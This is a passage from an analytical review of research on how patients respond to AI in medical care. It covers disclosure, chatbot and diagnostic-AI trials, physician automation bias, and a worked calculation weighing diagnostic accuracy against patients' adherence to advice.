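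The best argument against disclosure is that doctors already depend on many aids they do not usually discuss with patients. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) gives the examples of automatic readings of heart tracings and summaries of medical research, both of which influence treatment. If AI is one more such aid, disclosing it could alarm patients about something no riskier than what it replaced, and take up time they would rather spend on their treatment. A hospital that has warned its patients about a poorly tested tool may also feel less pressure to test it.

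The two sides could agree on many cases, because both arguments depend on how much the AI contributes. Agreement is harder for software that only marks suspicious spots. The law review article lists these marks among the ways AI steers a radiologist's attention and can end up helping to make the diagnosis. But participants in the vignette experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues trusted a doctor who used this kind of software at least as much as a doctor without AI.

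Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, favours "proportionate transparency". In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), she explains that there is little case law and that current consent rules do not necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases. One exception would be when a patient asks directly.

Consent law concerns information that could affect a patient's decision. Most Americans want to be told about AI, but that does not show the information would change their decisions. Patients who have received AI-assisted care are a better guide, though researchers have studied few of them.

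### Watching AI during a colonoscopy

During colonoscopies at Zealand University Hospital in Denmark, AI software marks possible polyps on a screen that the patient can see. *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Krogsgaard and colleagues, 2026) reports on six group discussions with 20 patients, held on average four weeks after the examination. Staff had told every patient about the AI, either just before or during the procedure, in words they thought suited that patient.

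The AI did not affect the patients' trust in the clinicians. They had been afraid of pain and of what the doctor might find, and the staff's kindness had helped. One patient said that the AI had not "put its arm around me". Many thought AI was better than people at some tasks and found it reassuring as an addition, but they did not want it to make decisions. They also worried that doctors would lose their skills by relying on it.

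Some patients had not particularly noticed the AI or did not remember hearing about it. Fourteen of the 20 had received midazolam, a sedative that can impair memory, and patients have little attention to spare for software during a colonoscopy. A clinic can therefore disclose its use of AI and still leave the patient with no belief about it. Label experiments that excluded people who had forgotten the label may overstate the effect of the same words in a hospital.

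The patients disagreed about how much people should be told about the AI. Some wanted the invitation letter to mention it so that people could refuse it, while many saw no need for a choice about one part of a voluntary procedure. Others expected an explanation to worry people. One imagined patients wondering whether AI meant a second tube and more pain. The patients wanted any written information from the hospital to be short, and one thought five lines would be enough. For older patients, they suggested replacing "AI" with "a machine with pattern recognition".

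Patients also thought that how much they were told should depend on how the AI affected their care. One said it would matter whether the AI influenced what the doctor removed or led to overtreatment. This is a more useful test than whether the clinic used AI, because it concerns what happens to the patient. It would also cover the case of the ophthalmologist whose software advised against treating a sick eye.

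The results probably overstate how content patients were. The doctor who led the discussions had recruited the patients and talked to all of them before the procedure, which may have made them reluctant to complain. Lagström and colleagues also left out patients whose examination had revealed a suspected cancer, the people with most reason to ask how the doctor and the software had reached their conclusion.

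### A chatbot with a doctor at the end

The French health insurer Alan runs a chat service where members ask doctors medical questions. Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Medical AI*, tested adding Mo, a chatbot built on large language models, to the service. Mo restated the patient's concern and asked whether they wanted to start with its help or wait for a doctor. Its messages had a different colour from a doctor's. A doctor had to review each message within 15 minutes, could take over at any point, and joined the conversation at the end to confirm the advice or add to it.

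Over three weeks in autumn 2024, the researchers offered Mo in 474 conversations, chosen randomly from 926 suitable ones. Of the patients who responded to the offer, 81% accepted, or 72% if those who did not respond in time are counted. The table gives the average ratings.

| | Mo offered | Doctor only |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.42 |
| Clarity of the information (1–4) | 3.73 | 3.62 |
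| Trust in the information (1–4) | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Feeling heard and understood (1–4) | 3.72 | 3.70 |

Patients in the Mo group were more satisfied and found the information clearer, while trust and perceived empathy were about the same. A doctor had normally endorsed or corrected Mo's advice before patients gave their ratings, so the trust rating applies to AI advice that a doctor had checked. Patients might have trusted Mo's advice less without the doctor's message. Speed may explain some of the satisfaction, since the typical reply arrived within 12 seconds with Mo, compared with almost five minutes from doctors alone.

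A bigger problem is that only 20% of the conversations received a rating, and the share was lower with Mo (17%) than without (24%). Chance would rarely produce a gap that large between random groups of this size, so being offered Mo probably affected who gave a rating. If patients in the Mo group had responded at the same rate as the others, they would have given about 33 ratings beyond the roughly 81 received. An average of 4.0 out of 5 across those 33 would have eliminated Mo's advantage in satisfaction. Since 4.0 is not a low score, that advantage is fragile. The result for trust is also fragile, because people who distrusted the chatbot may have left without rating it.

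Alan funded the study, and all but one of the researchers were Alan employees with stock options. The chat users averaged about 32 years old and already used an app to consult doctors.

### An AI interview before the appointment

AMIE, a conversational AI from Google, prepared patients for a visit they were going to make anyway, whereas Mo answered questions in a doctor's place, at least at first. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. It asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. A different doctor watched every chat live and talked to the patient afterwards to correct any errors.

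Patients filled in a questionnaire about their general attitudes to AI before the chat, after it and after their appointment with the doctor. After the chat, they thought AI was more useful and worried about it less. The improvement was still there after the appointment.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the chat caused the change. Patients answered the second questionnaire after talking to the supervising doctor, who may have reassured them. A general attitude to AI is also different from trust in a particular system. When patients rated AMIE itself, most answers were favourable, but patients gave neutral answers more often about its honesty and trustworthiness, and about its handling of confidential information, than about its other qualities.

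Many of the 20 participants interviewed had been sceptical at first but came to describe AMIE as empathetic, and its plain language made them feel understood. They also valued its detailed questions, which gave the doctor a specific account of their problem instead of the usual checklist. This is not strong evidence against uniqueness neglect, because the patients were partly comparing AMIE with a form, and an AI that asks follow-up questions can easily seem more personal than a form.

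### Advice that competes with the doctor's

In a large experiment at a Chinese hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before an outpatient visit. In a survey, these patients reported being less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice than patients without access.

The chatbot routinely cautioned against medication, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, and readily recommended tests. Some patients must have arrived with advice their doctor disagreed with. The doctors partly gave way, prescribing less and ordering more tests for patients with access to the chatbot, particularly if the doctors were receptive to patients' views. Satisfaction still fell. The researchers describe this as a shift in the balance of authority between patients and physicians.

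The hospital experiment suggests that consulting a chatbot can strain a patient's relationship with their doctor. The earlier survey of Chinese patients who consulted AI about their symptoms suggested the opposite, but it is weaker evidence because, unlike the experiment, it could not separate cause from effect. A chatbot whose advice was closer to the doctors' own might not have strained the relationship.

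The Boston and Chinese results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. After using a chatbot, a patient could think better of AI and worse of her doctor. In Boston, AMIE also presented its suggestions as topics for the appointment, and the clinic sent the doctor the transcript, which made the AI part of the visit rather than an alternative to it.

### Why real care looks better than imagined care

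In the label experiments, mentioning AI typically lowered trust by about a third of a standard deviation. Neither the Danish patients' reports nor Alan's ratings show such a loss. The contrast is smaller when similar kinds of software are compared. The colonoscopy software mainly marks things for the doctor to look at, and similar software had no negative effect in the German vignettes either.

Alan's trial changed both the advice and its source, so Mo's clearer and faster replies could have hidden a loss of trust, much as the appeal of the AI's replies at Duke outweighed the effect of the label. To measure any such loss, Alan would have had to deceive patients by sending some of Mo's messages under a doctor's name.

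People who dislike AI could also avoid these studies. In Boston, the clinic had 1,452 urgent appointments during the study period, and 140 patients agreed by phone to take part. They needed a computer and English as their primary language, and they received $25, later $50. At Alan, 81 people declined Mo. The Danish patients had volunteered for discussions of almost an hour and a half. Participants in a vignette experiment sign up before they know whether they will read about AI, so these experiments include more of the people who would have refused.

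The patients who stayed had a doctor available. A patient who knows that a doctor will check the AI's advice can accept its help without trusting it much. The Chinese experiment partly fits this explanation, because the chatbot's advice in that experiment could conflict with the doctor's.

Real patients also benefit from the care they rate, unlike people who read a vignette about a doctor using AI. Alan's patients had their questions answered, and the Danish patients had got through an examination they dreaded. Relief or gratitude could raise their ratings of everything involved, including the software. Neither study can show how people respond when AI contributes to bad news, because the Danish study excluded suspected cancers and Mo did not handle cases of mental distress.

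### What a trial of disclosure would need

None of these studies compared patients who knew about the AI with similar patients who received the same care without knowing. A trial could do so by randomly assigning patients to care without AI, AI-assisted care with no mention of the AI, or the same AI-assisted care with disclosure. Comparing the first two groups would show how the AI changes the care itself, and comparing the last two would show the effect of telling patients about it.

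The trial should include every eligible patient, since asking for volunteers would again filter out wary patients. Consent is the main obstacle, because a form that explains the study would reveal the AI's involvement to everyone. An ethics committee might allow researchers to assign whole clinics or weeks at random and inform patients afterwards. In Texas, it would be illegal to leave one group uninformed, so researchers there could compare only the wording or timing of disclosure. California's rules would allow the full design if a doctor made the diagnosis.

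Such a trial would also have to be larger than most of the studies so far. With the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the numbers for each of the two groups being compared are roughly as follows:

| Effect of disclosure | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| Trust falls by 0.3 standard deviations, as in the advertisements | 175 |
| The same, but only half of the patients notice the disclosure | 700 |
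| Satisfied ratings fall from 81% to 78%, as at Duke | 2,800 |

The second row follows from the first because if half of the patients miss the disclosure, the average effect is halved, and detecting it takes four times as many people. Assigning whole clinics instead of individual patients would raise all three numbers, because patients of the same clinic tend to give similar answers.

Researchers should ask patients about trust before asking what they believe the AI did, since the second question could suggest the idea to people who had never thought of it. They could also use clinic records to see who came back in six months or asked for a second opinion. Records would cover patients who ignore questionnaires, avoiding the nonresponse that weakened Mo's trial.

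## Whether trust and perceived personalisation follow the quality of the decision

A trial of disclosure could show how much trust patients lose when they learn that AI was involved, but not whether they are right to lose it, which depends on the quality of the decisions. Patients have good reason to trust AI less if it makes their care less accurate or less individual, but their distrust may harm them if it makes their care better. Patients' beliefs can also change the quality of their care, because they may tell a machine less than they would tell a doctor. They also benefit from good advice only if they understand and follow it.

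Few studies have measured both patients' trust and the quality of the decisions, so most of this section compares the reactions described so far with separate evidence on how well AI and doctors perform.

### Accuracy with and without AI

The strongest evidence on AI-assisted care comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that in the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

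Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

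| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AusDoc's headline overstates the first result. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the data rule out an increase of more than 18%. The higher sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). AI-assisted screening was therefore about as safe as standard screening and probably found more of the cancers.

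It also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms in the AI group had one reader instead of two. People in the experiments valued a clinician's involvement highly, so a woman who learned that her mammogram had only one reader might well feel that she had received less attention, even though the screening was no less accurate.

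Reading mammograms is a narrow task, and most consultations also involve deciding what to test, prescribe and advise. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) describes an April 2026 experiment with 101 US generalist physicians, using cases drawn from real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician wrote plans for six patients: two without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the plans against lists of possible actions that specialists had rated for benefit and harm.

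Physicians with access to AI wrote modestly better plans, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out good suggestions from the AI. If they had included all of them, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial that found no clear gain. Physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, while the model alone did much better than either group.

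How the AI presents its advice matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, physicians who saw the AI's standard answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate than those without AI, though either difference could be due to chance.

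These results give patients little reason to expect worse decisions on average when a doctor uses AI. Trust fell in the label experiments even though using AI typically improves the quality of decisions.

### Doctors who accept wrong output

Patients often worry more specifically that a wrong suggestion will mislead the doctor, and this does happen. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into these suggestions. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the errors affected three of the six cases, and the average score was 73.3% in the group with errors and 84.9% in the group without.

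An AI that is wrong in half of all cases would be unusually inaccurate, so the trial shows that doctors can be misled but not how often it happens. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used an AI's natural errors instead. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first on their own. They then saw the AI's answer with the textbook and guideline passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

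The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

The cited passages strongly affected which advice the physicians accepted. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or the AI was right at first, but not both.

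| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| AI wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, about two-thirds of the physicians who had been right switched to it. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may have had more misleading citations. But supporting reasons seem to sway doctors much as they swayed the lay people in Liu and colleagues' study.

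These physicians all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which is the order that reassured participants in the German experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues. They still abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases in the bottom row. They might have done worse if they had seen the AI's answer first, but no group did. Patients therefore have a sensible reason to prefer a doctor who judges first, but they may overestimate how much this protects them.

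In the dermatology study, 3.1% of all decisions changed from right to wrong. The figure was similar in *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, where doctors used written reports to classify deposits in the arteries of the neck. With AI, junior doctors went from right to wrong in 33 of 800 readings (4.1%), while their most common error fell from 88 cases to 21. AI does sometimes mislead doctors, as a patient might fear, but this was fairly uncommon, and in both studies AI prevented more mistakes than it caused.

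Evidence from actual clinics is consistent with this, but less complete. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes AI advice to clinicians in African primary care. Evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), and judged that clinicians had fully adopted 25 of these and partly adopted 42. In roughly one consultation in 22, the clinician seems to have acted at least partly on advice that could do harm. The evaluators judged possible harm from records, and these figures do not show how many patients were harmed.

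Doctors' trust can also become better calibrated. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained planted errors in three of six cases. Some also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on the assessments of three other AI models. These physicians scored significantly higher than those who saw only the advice. A patient who hears "I used AI" gets no such signal about her own case, so she can only become more or less wary of AI in general.

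### Are the decisions less individual?

High average accuracy does not answer the concern behind uniqueness neglect, because the errors could fall mainly on unusual patients.

To measure real tailoring, researchers could describe the same patient twice, changing one fact, in two kinds of test. In the first, the changed fact should alter the advice, such as whether the woman at the eye clinic still takes her tablets or stopped last month. In the second, it should make no difference to the advice. Doctors could take both tests with and without AI, and patients could say how personal each decision seemed. None of the trials above did this.

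Wu and colleagues came close to the second kind of test, though only for AI working alone. Physicians picked ten changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not have affected the recommendations. All the models did worse on the changed cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a similar test of ChatGPT Health, a service OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms.

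This is the opposite of what patients fear, because the AI's advice depended on details that should not have affected it. A patient might find such advice more personal, since it reflects what she said about her family.

The African study comes closest to measuring tailoring directly. Evaluators rated whether the AI's advice suited the patient's social and cultural circumstances and the resources available. They found no conflict in 78% of consultations and fully adapted advice in another 21%. Only seven responses had a problem. But "no conflict" is a low standard, because generic advice that happens to suit the patient also meets it. The ratings also do not compare the AI's advice with what the clinicians would have recommended on their own, so they cannot show whether AI made care more or less individual.

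Brodeur and colleagues compared AMIE with doctors at the Boston clinic where patients chatted with it before an appointment. Physicians who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated its treatment plans about as appropriate and safe as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. A practical plan has to work in the patient's situation, so the doctors may have tailored their plans better. But the doctors had also met the patients and received AMIE's notes, while AMIE had only the chat, so their advantage may come from having more information rather than from using it better.

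Doctors do not always tailor care well either. *On paper it was a surgical success*, an interview study with medical specialists in the Netherlands, found that the specialists considered a patient's circumstances important but struggled to take them into account systematically. They recalled more cases in which they had done so than in which they had not, probably because a missed circumstance is hard to recognise afterwards. A patient who assumes a doctor would have noticed what was special about her is comparing AI with an ideal doctor.

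An AI can also make care look personalised without improving it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues told doctors that an AI had classified patients with an invented disease as highly or weakly sensitive to a treatment. The classification was false. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in one experiment and did nothing for either in the other, according to Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026). Although the doctors could see which patients recovered, they gave the treatment more often to the "highly sensitive" patients and thought it worked better for them.

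A patient in the "highly sensitive" group could reasonably feel that her doctor had chosen the treatment specifically for her, even though the treatment was useless in the second experiment. The researchers used a simple simulation and acknowledge that the effect may be weaker in real practice, especially in specialties that constantly adjust treatment. Even so, the study shows why perceived personalisation is a poor guide to quality. Patients can tell that a doctor has treated them differently from others, but usually not whether the difference was justified.

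### What patients tell a machine

A patient's belief about who will read their report can also affect the decision before anyone makes it. Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues, some of whom also ran several of the label experiments, published a study of this in *Nature Health* in May 2026. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes how 500 people wrote reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. The researchers led them to believe that either an AI chatbot or a doctor would read the reports.

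Reports written for the chatbot were less suitable for judging how urgently the person needed care. They were also shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6 for the doctor. The university's account does not include the scoring method or the size of the drop in suitability, so length is the only indication of how large the effect was.

The difference of 27 characters, or about 11%, is roughly the length of "It started quite suddenly." Since suitability fell too, people must have left out or blurred some medical information. Some of the difference may also come from greetings or thank-yous to a doctor, which make a report longer but not more useful.

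Most participants described symptoms they did not have. People who are really ill have more reason to be thorough and do not have to invent the details. The effect also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time, which makes it less likely to be a product of role-playing. But these people were still taking part in a study and did not need help from whoever read their descriptions.

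Kunde suggests uniqueness neglect as a likely cause, since people who expect a machine to match them to a standard pattern may see little point in giving details. The university also mentions doubts about the AI's diagnostic ability and worries about privacy. The reported results do not show which of these was responsible. People might also write less to a chatbot because they are used to typing short queries into search engines.

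If uniqueness neglect is the cause, a patient's fear of being treated like everyone else can make the advice she gets less personal. She expects the AI to overlook her circumstances, so she does not mention them, and the AI gives her standard advice, which then seems to confirm her fear. A survey taken afterwards would show both low perceived personalisation and less individual advice, so her perception would appear to have followed the quality of the advice, when her expectation had lowered it.

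The experiment concerned a chatbot that reads the report itself, whereas in an AI-assisted consultation a doctor can notice a vague answer and ask again. Participants in the study by Riedl and colleagues did expect to disclose less to a doctor using AI than to a doctor alone, but they were only predicting their own behaviour.

An AI can also ask follow-up questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of an AI built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, while the other four kept asking questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Some participants also reported what a health professional had diagnosed. The versions that asked more questions included this diagnosis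 among their top five suggestions in 72% to 78% of cases, and their accuracy was on average about 28% higher than that of the user-led version. Good questions can therefore draw out much of what people omit, whatever their reason.

### Accurate AI and poor decisions

Even with a complete description and an accurate AI, a patient may still make a poor decision. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written with doctors, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. Some used one of three chatbots, and the others used any source they liked, mostly a search engine.

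| | AI alone | People using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People usually quote the first row, which shows a loss of 60 percentage points in naming the condition between the AI's own answers and the users' conclusions. But patients can do well without naming their condition as long as they seek the right care. For choosing the right care, the loss was about 12 points, and the AI's own advice was wrong in more than four cases out of ten. Much of the poor result in choosing care therefore came from the AI's own errors rather than from the conversation.

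People without a chatbot did at least as well as people with one at naming a relevant condition and choosing what to do. Those without a chatbot named a relevant condition more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

Users often left out important information, and small differences in wording had large effects on the AI's advice. Even a short phrase omitted from a message to a chatbot could be the most important detail. For example, two participants described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding on the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the AI correctly told them to seek help immediately. The other reported a "terrible headache", and the AI suggested resting in a dark room.

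Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* explains that the chatbots often mentioned the right condition, but participants did not always notice or remember it. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the replies frequently mixed good and bad recommendations, and that users struggled to tell them apart. This is direct evidence of poor calibration. It is consistent with the experiments by Shekar and colleagues, in which readers placed high trust even in AI answers from the low-accuracy group.

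The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, were among the best available in late 2024 but are now several generations old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the models in this study could already identify the relevant condition in almost every case. The improvements that matter are asking better questions and giving clearer answers, which most recent tests do not measure. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a comparison in which all 21 models, including GPT-5, reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, working from prepared cases with no patient involved. The test of ChatGPT Health also used written cases, and the service rated more than half of the emergencies as less urgent than they were.

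*SymptomAI* is the best recent evidence with real users, and it shows that a better interview helps the AI. However, its accuracy figures are for the AI's list of diagnoses, not for what users concluded from the list or did next. They correspond to the "AI alone" column in the table above, except that a real person supplied the information. The experiment by Bean and colleagues has not been repeated with current models, so the 34.5% figure may not reflect what people achieve with AI today.

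Physicians have a milder form of the same problem. When physicians in the experiment by Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 on a case, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it, and they left out many of its good suggestions. Doctors can still use their medical knowledge to judge a suggestion, while patients mostly have to go by how the answer sounds. Patients give a lot of weight to an AI's stated performance, as Bracic and colleagues found, but they have difficulty telling how good the advice itself is.

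A more direct check is whether patients who got a wrong answer from an AI trusted it less. Brodeur and colleagues collected patients' ratings of AMIE and their final diagnoses, but AMIE missed the diagnosis in only 10 of 98 cases, too few for a reliable comparison. Breda and colleagues have more data for this comparison, with a satisfaction survey and 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis.

### Weighing accuracy against adherence

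If AI improves a doctor's advice but disclosure makes patients less willing to follow it, the two effects work against each other. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how they might balance. Suppose a clinic's advice is correct for 80% of patients without AI and 88% with it. Suppose also that 90% of patients normally follow the advice, but only 85% do so when they know about the AI. The share of patients who receive correct advice and follow it is the product of the two percentages:

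- without AI: 0.80 × 0.90 = 72.0%
- with AI and disclosure: 0.88 × 0.85 = 74.8%

The clinic's patients are better off with AI by 2.8 percentage points, even though fewer of them follow the advice. The gain would disappear if adherence fell to about 82% (72 ÷ 88). Below that, patients would do better with a less accurate doctor whom they trusted more.

How far adherence can fall before the gain is lost depends on how much AI improves the advice. If AI raised the share of correct advice only from 80% to 82%, the gain would disappear once adherence fell to about 88%. If lower trust reduced adherence to 85%, 69.7% of patients would receive and follow correct advice, fewer than without AI.

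The calculation so far leaves out patients who follow wrong advice. The next table includes them and adds a clinic that uses AI without telling anyone.

| | Correct advice | Patients who follow it | Follow correct advice | Follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 90% | 72.0% | 18.0% |
| AI, disclosed | 88% | 85% | 74.8% | 10.2% |
| AI, not disclosed | 88% | 90% | 79.2% | 10.8% |

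AI looks better when wrong advice is counted, because far fewer patients act on an error when AI is involved. The size of the improvement depends on the illness. A patient who follows wrong advice to wait could lose her sight, while an unnecessary check-up would take an afternoon.

The share of patients who follow correct advice is highest when the clinic doesn't tell them AI was involved. But this calculation depends on no patient finding out later, and it leaves out disclosure laws and the value that most people place on being told. A clinic that does tell patients could try to keep adherence high in other ways, for example by having the doctor explain how he reached his own conclusion.

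The real adherence rates are unknown. The vignette experiments measured only people's stated willingness to follow advice, not how many patients would fail to take a tablet or return in six months. The calculation also counts everyone who does not follow the advice as never getting the right treatment, although some would get it a little later, after a second opinion.

It also assumes that patients follow correct and incorrect advice equally often. If the 5% who dropped out after disclosure were mostly people given wrong advice, their distrust would protect them. The evidence gives little reason to expect this, since patients can rarely tell which advice is wrong.

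Finally, disclosure might lower the share of correct advice from 88% if patients who know about the AI describe their symptoms less fully. With 85% of patients following the advice, the benefit of AI would disappear if that share fell to about 84.7% (72 ÷ 85), a drop of just over three percentage points. A doctor could prevent this by asking about whatever the patient left out.
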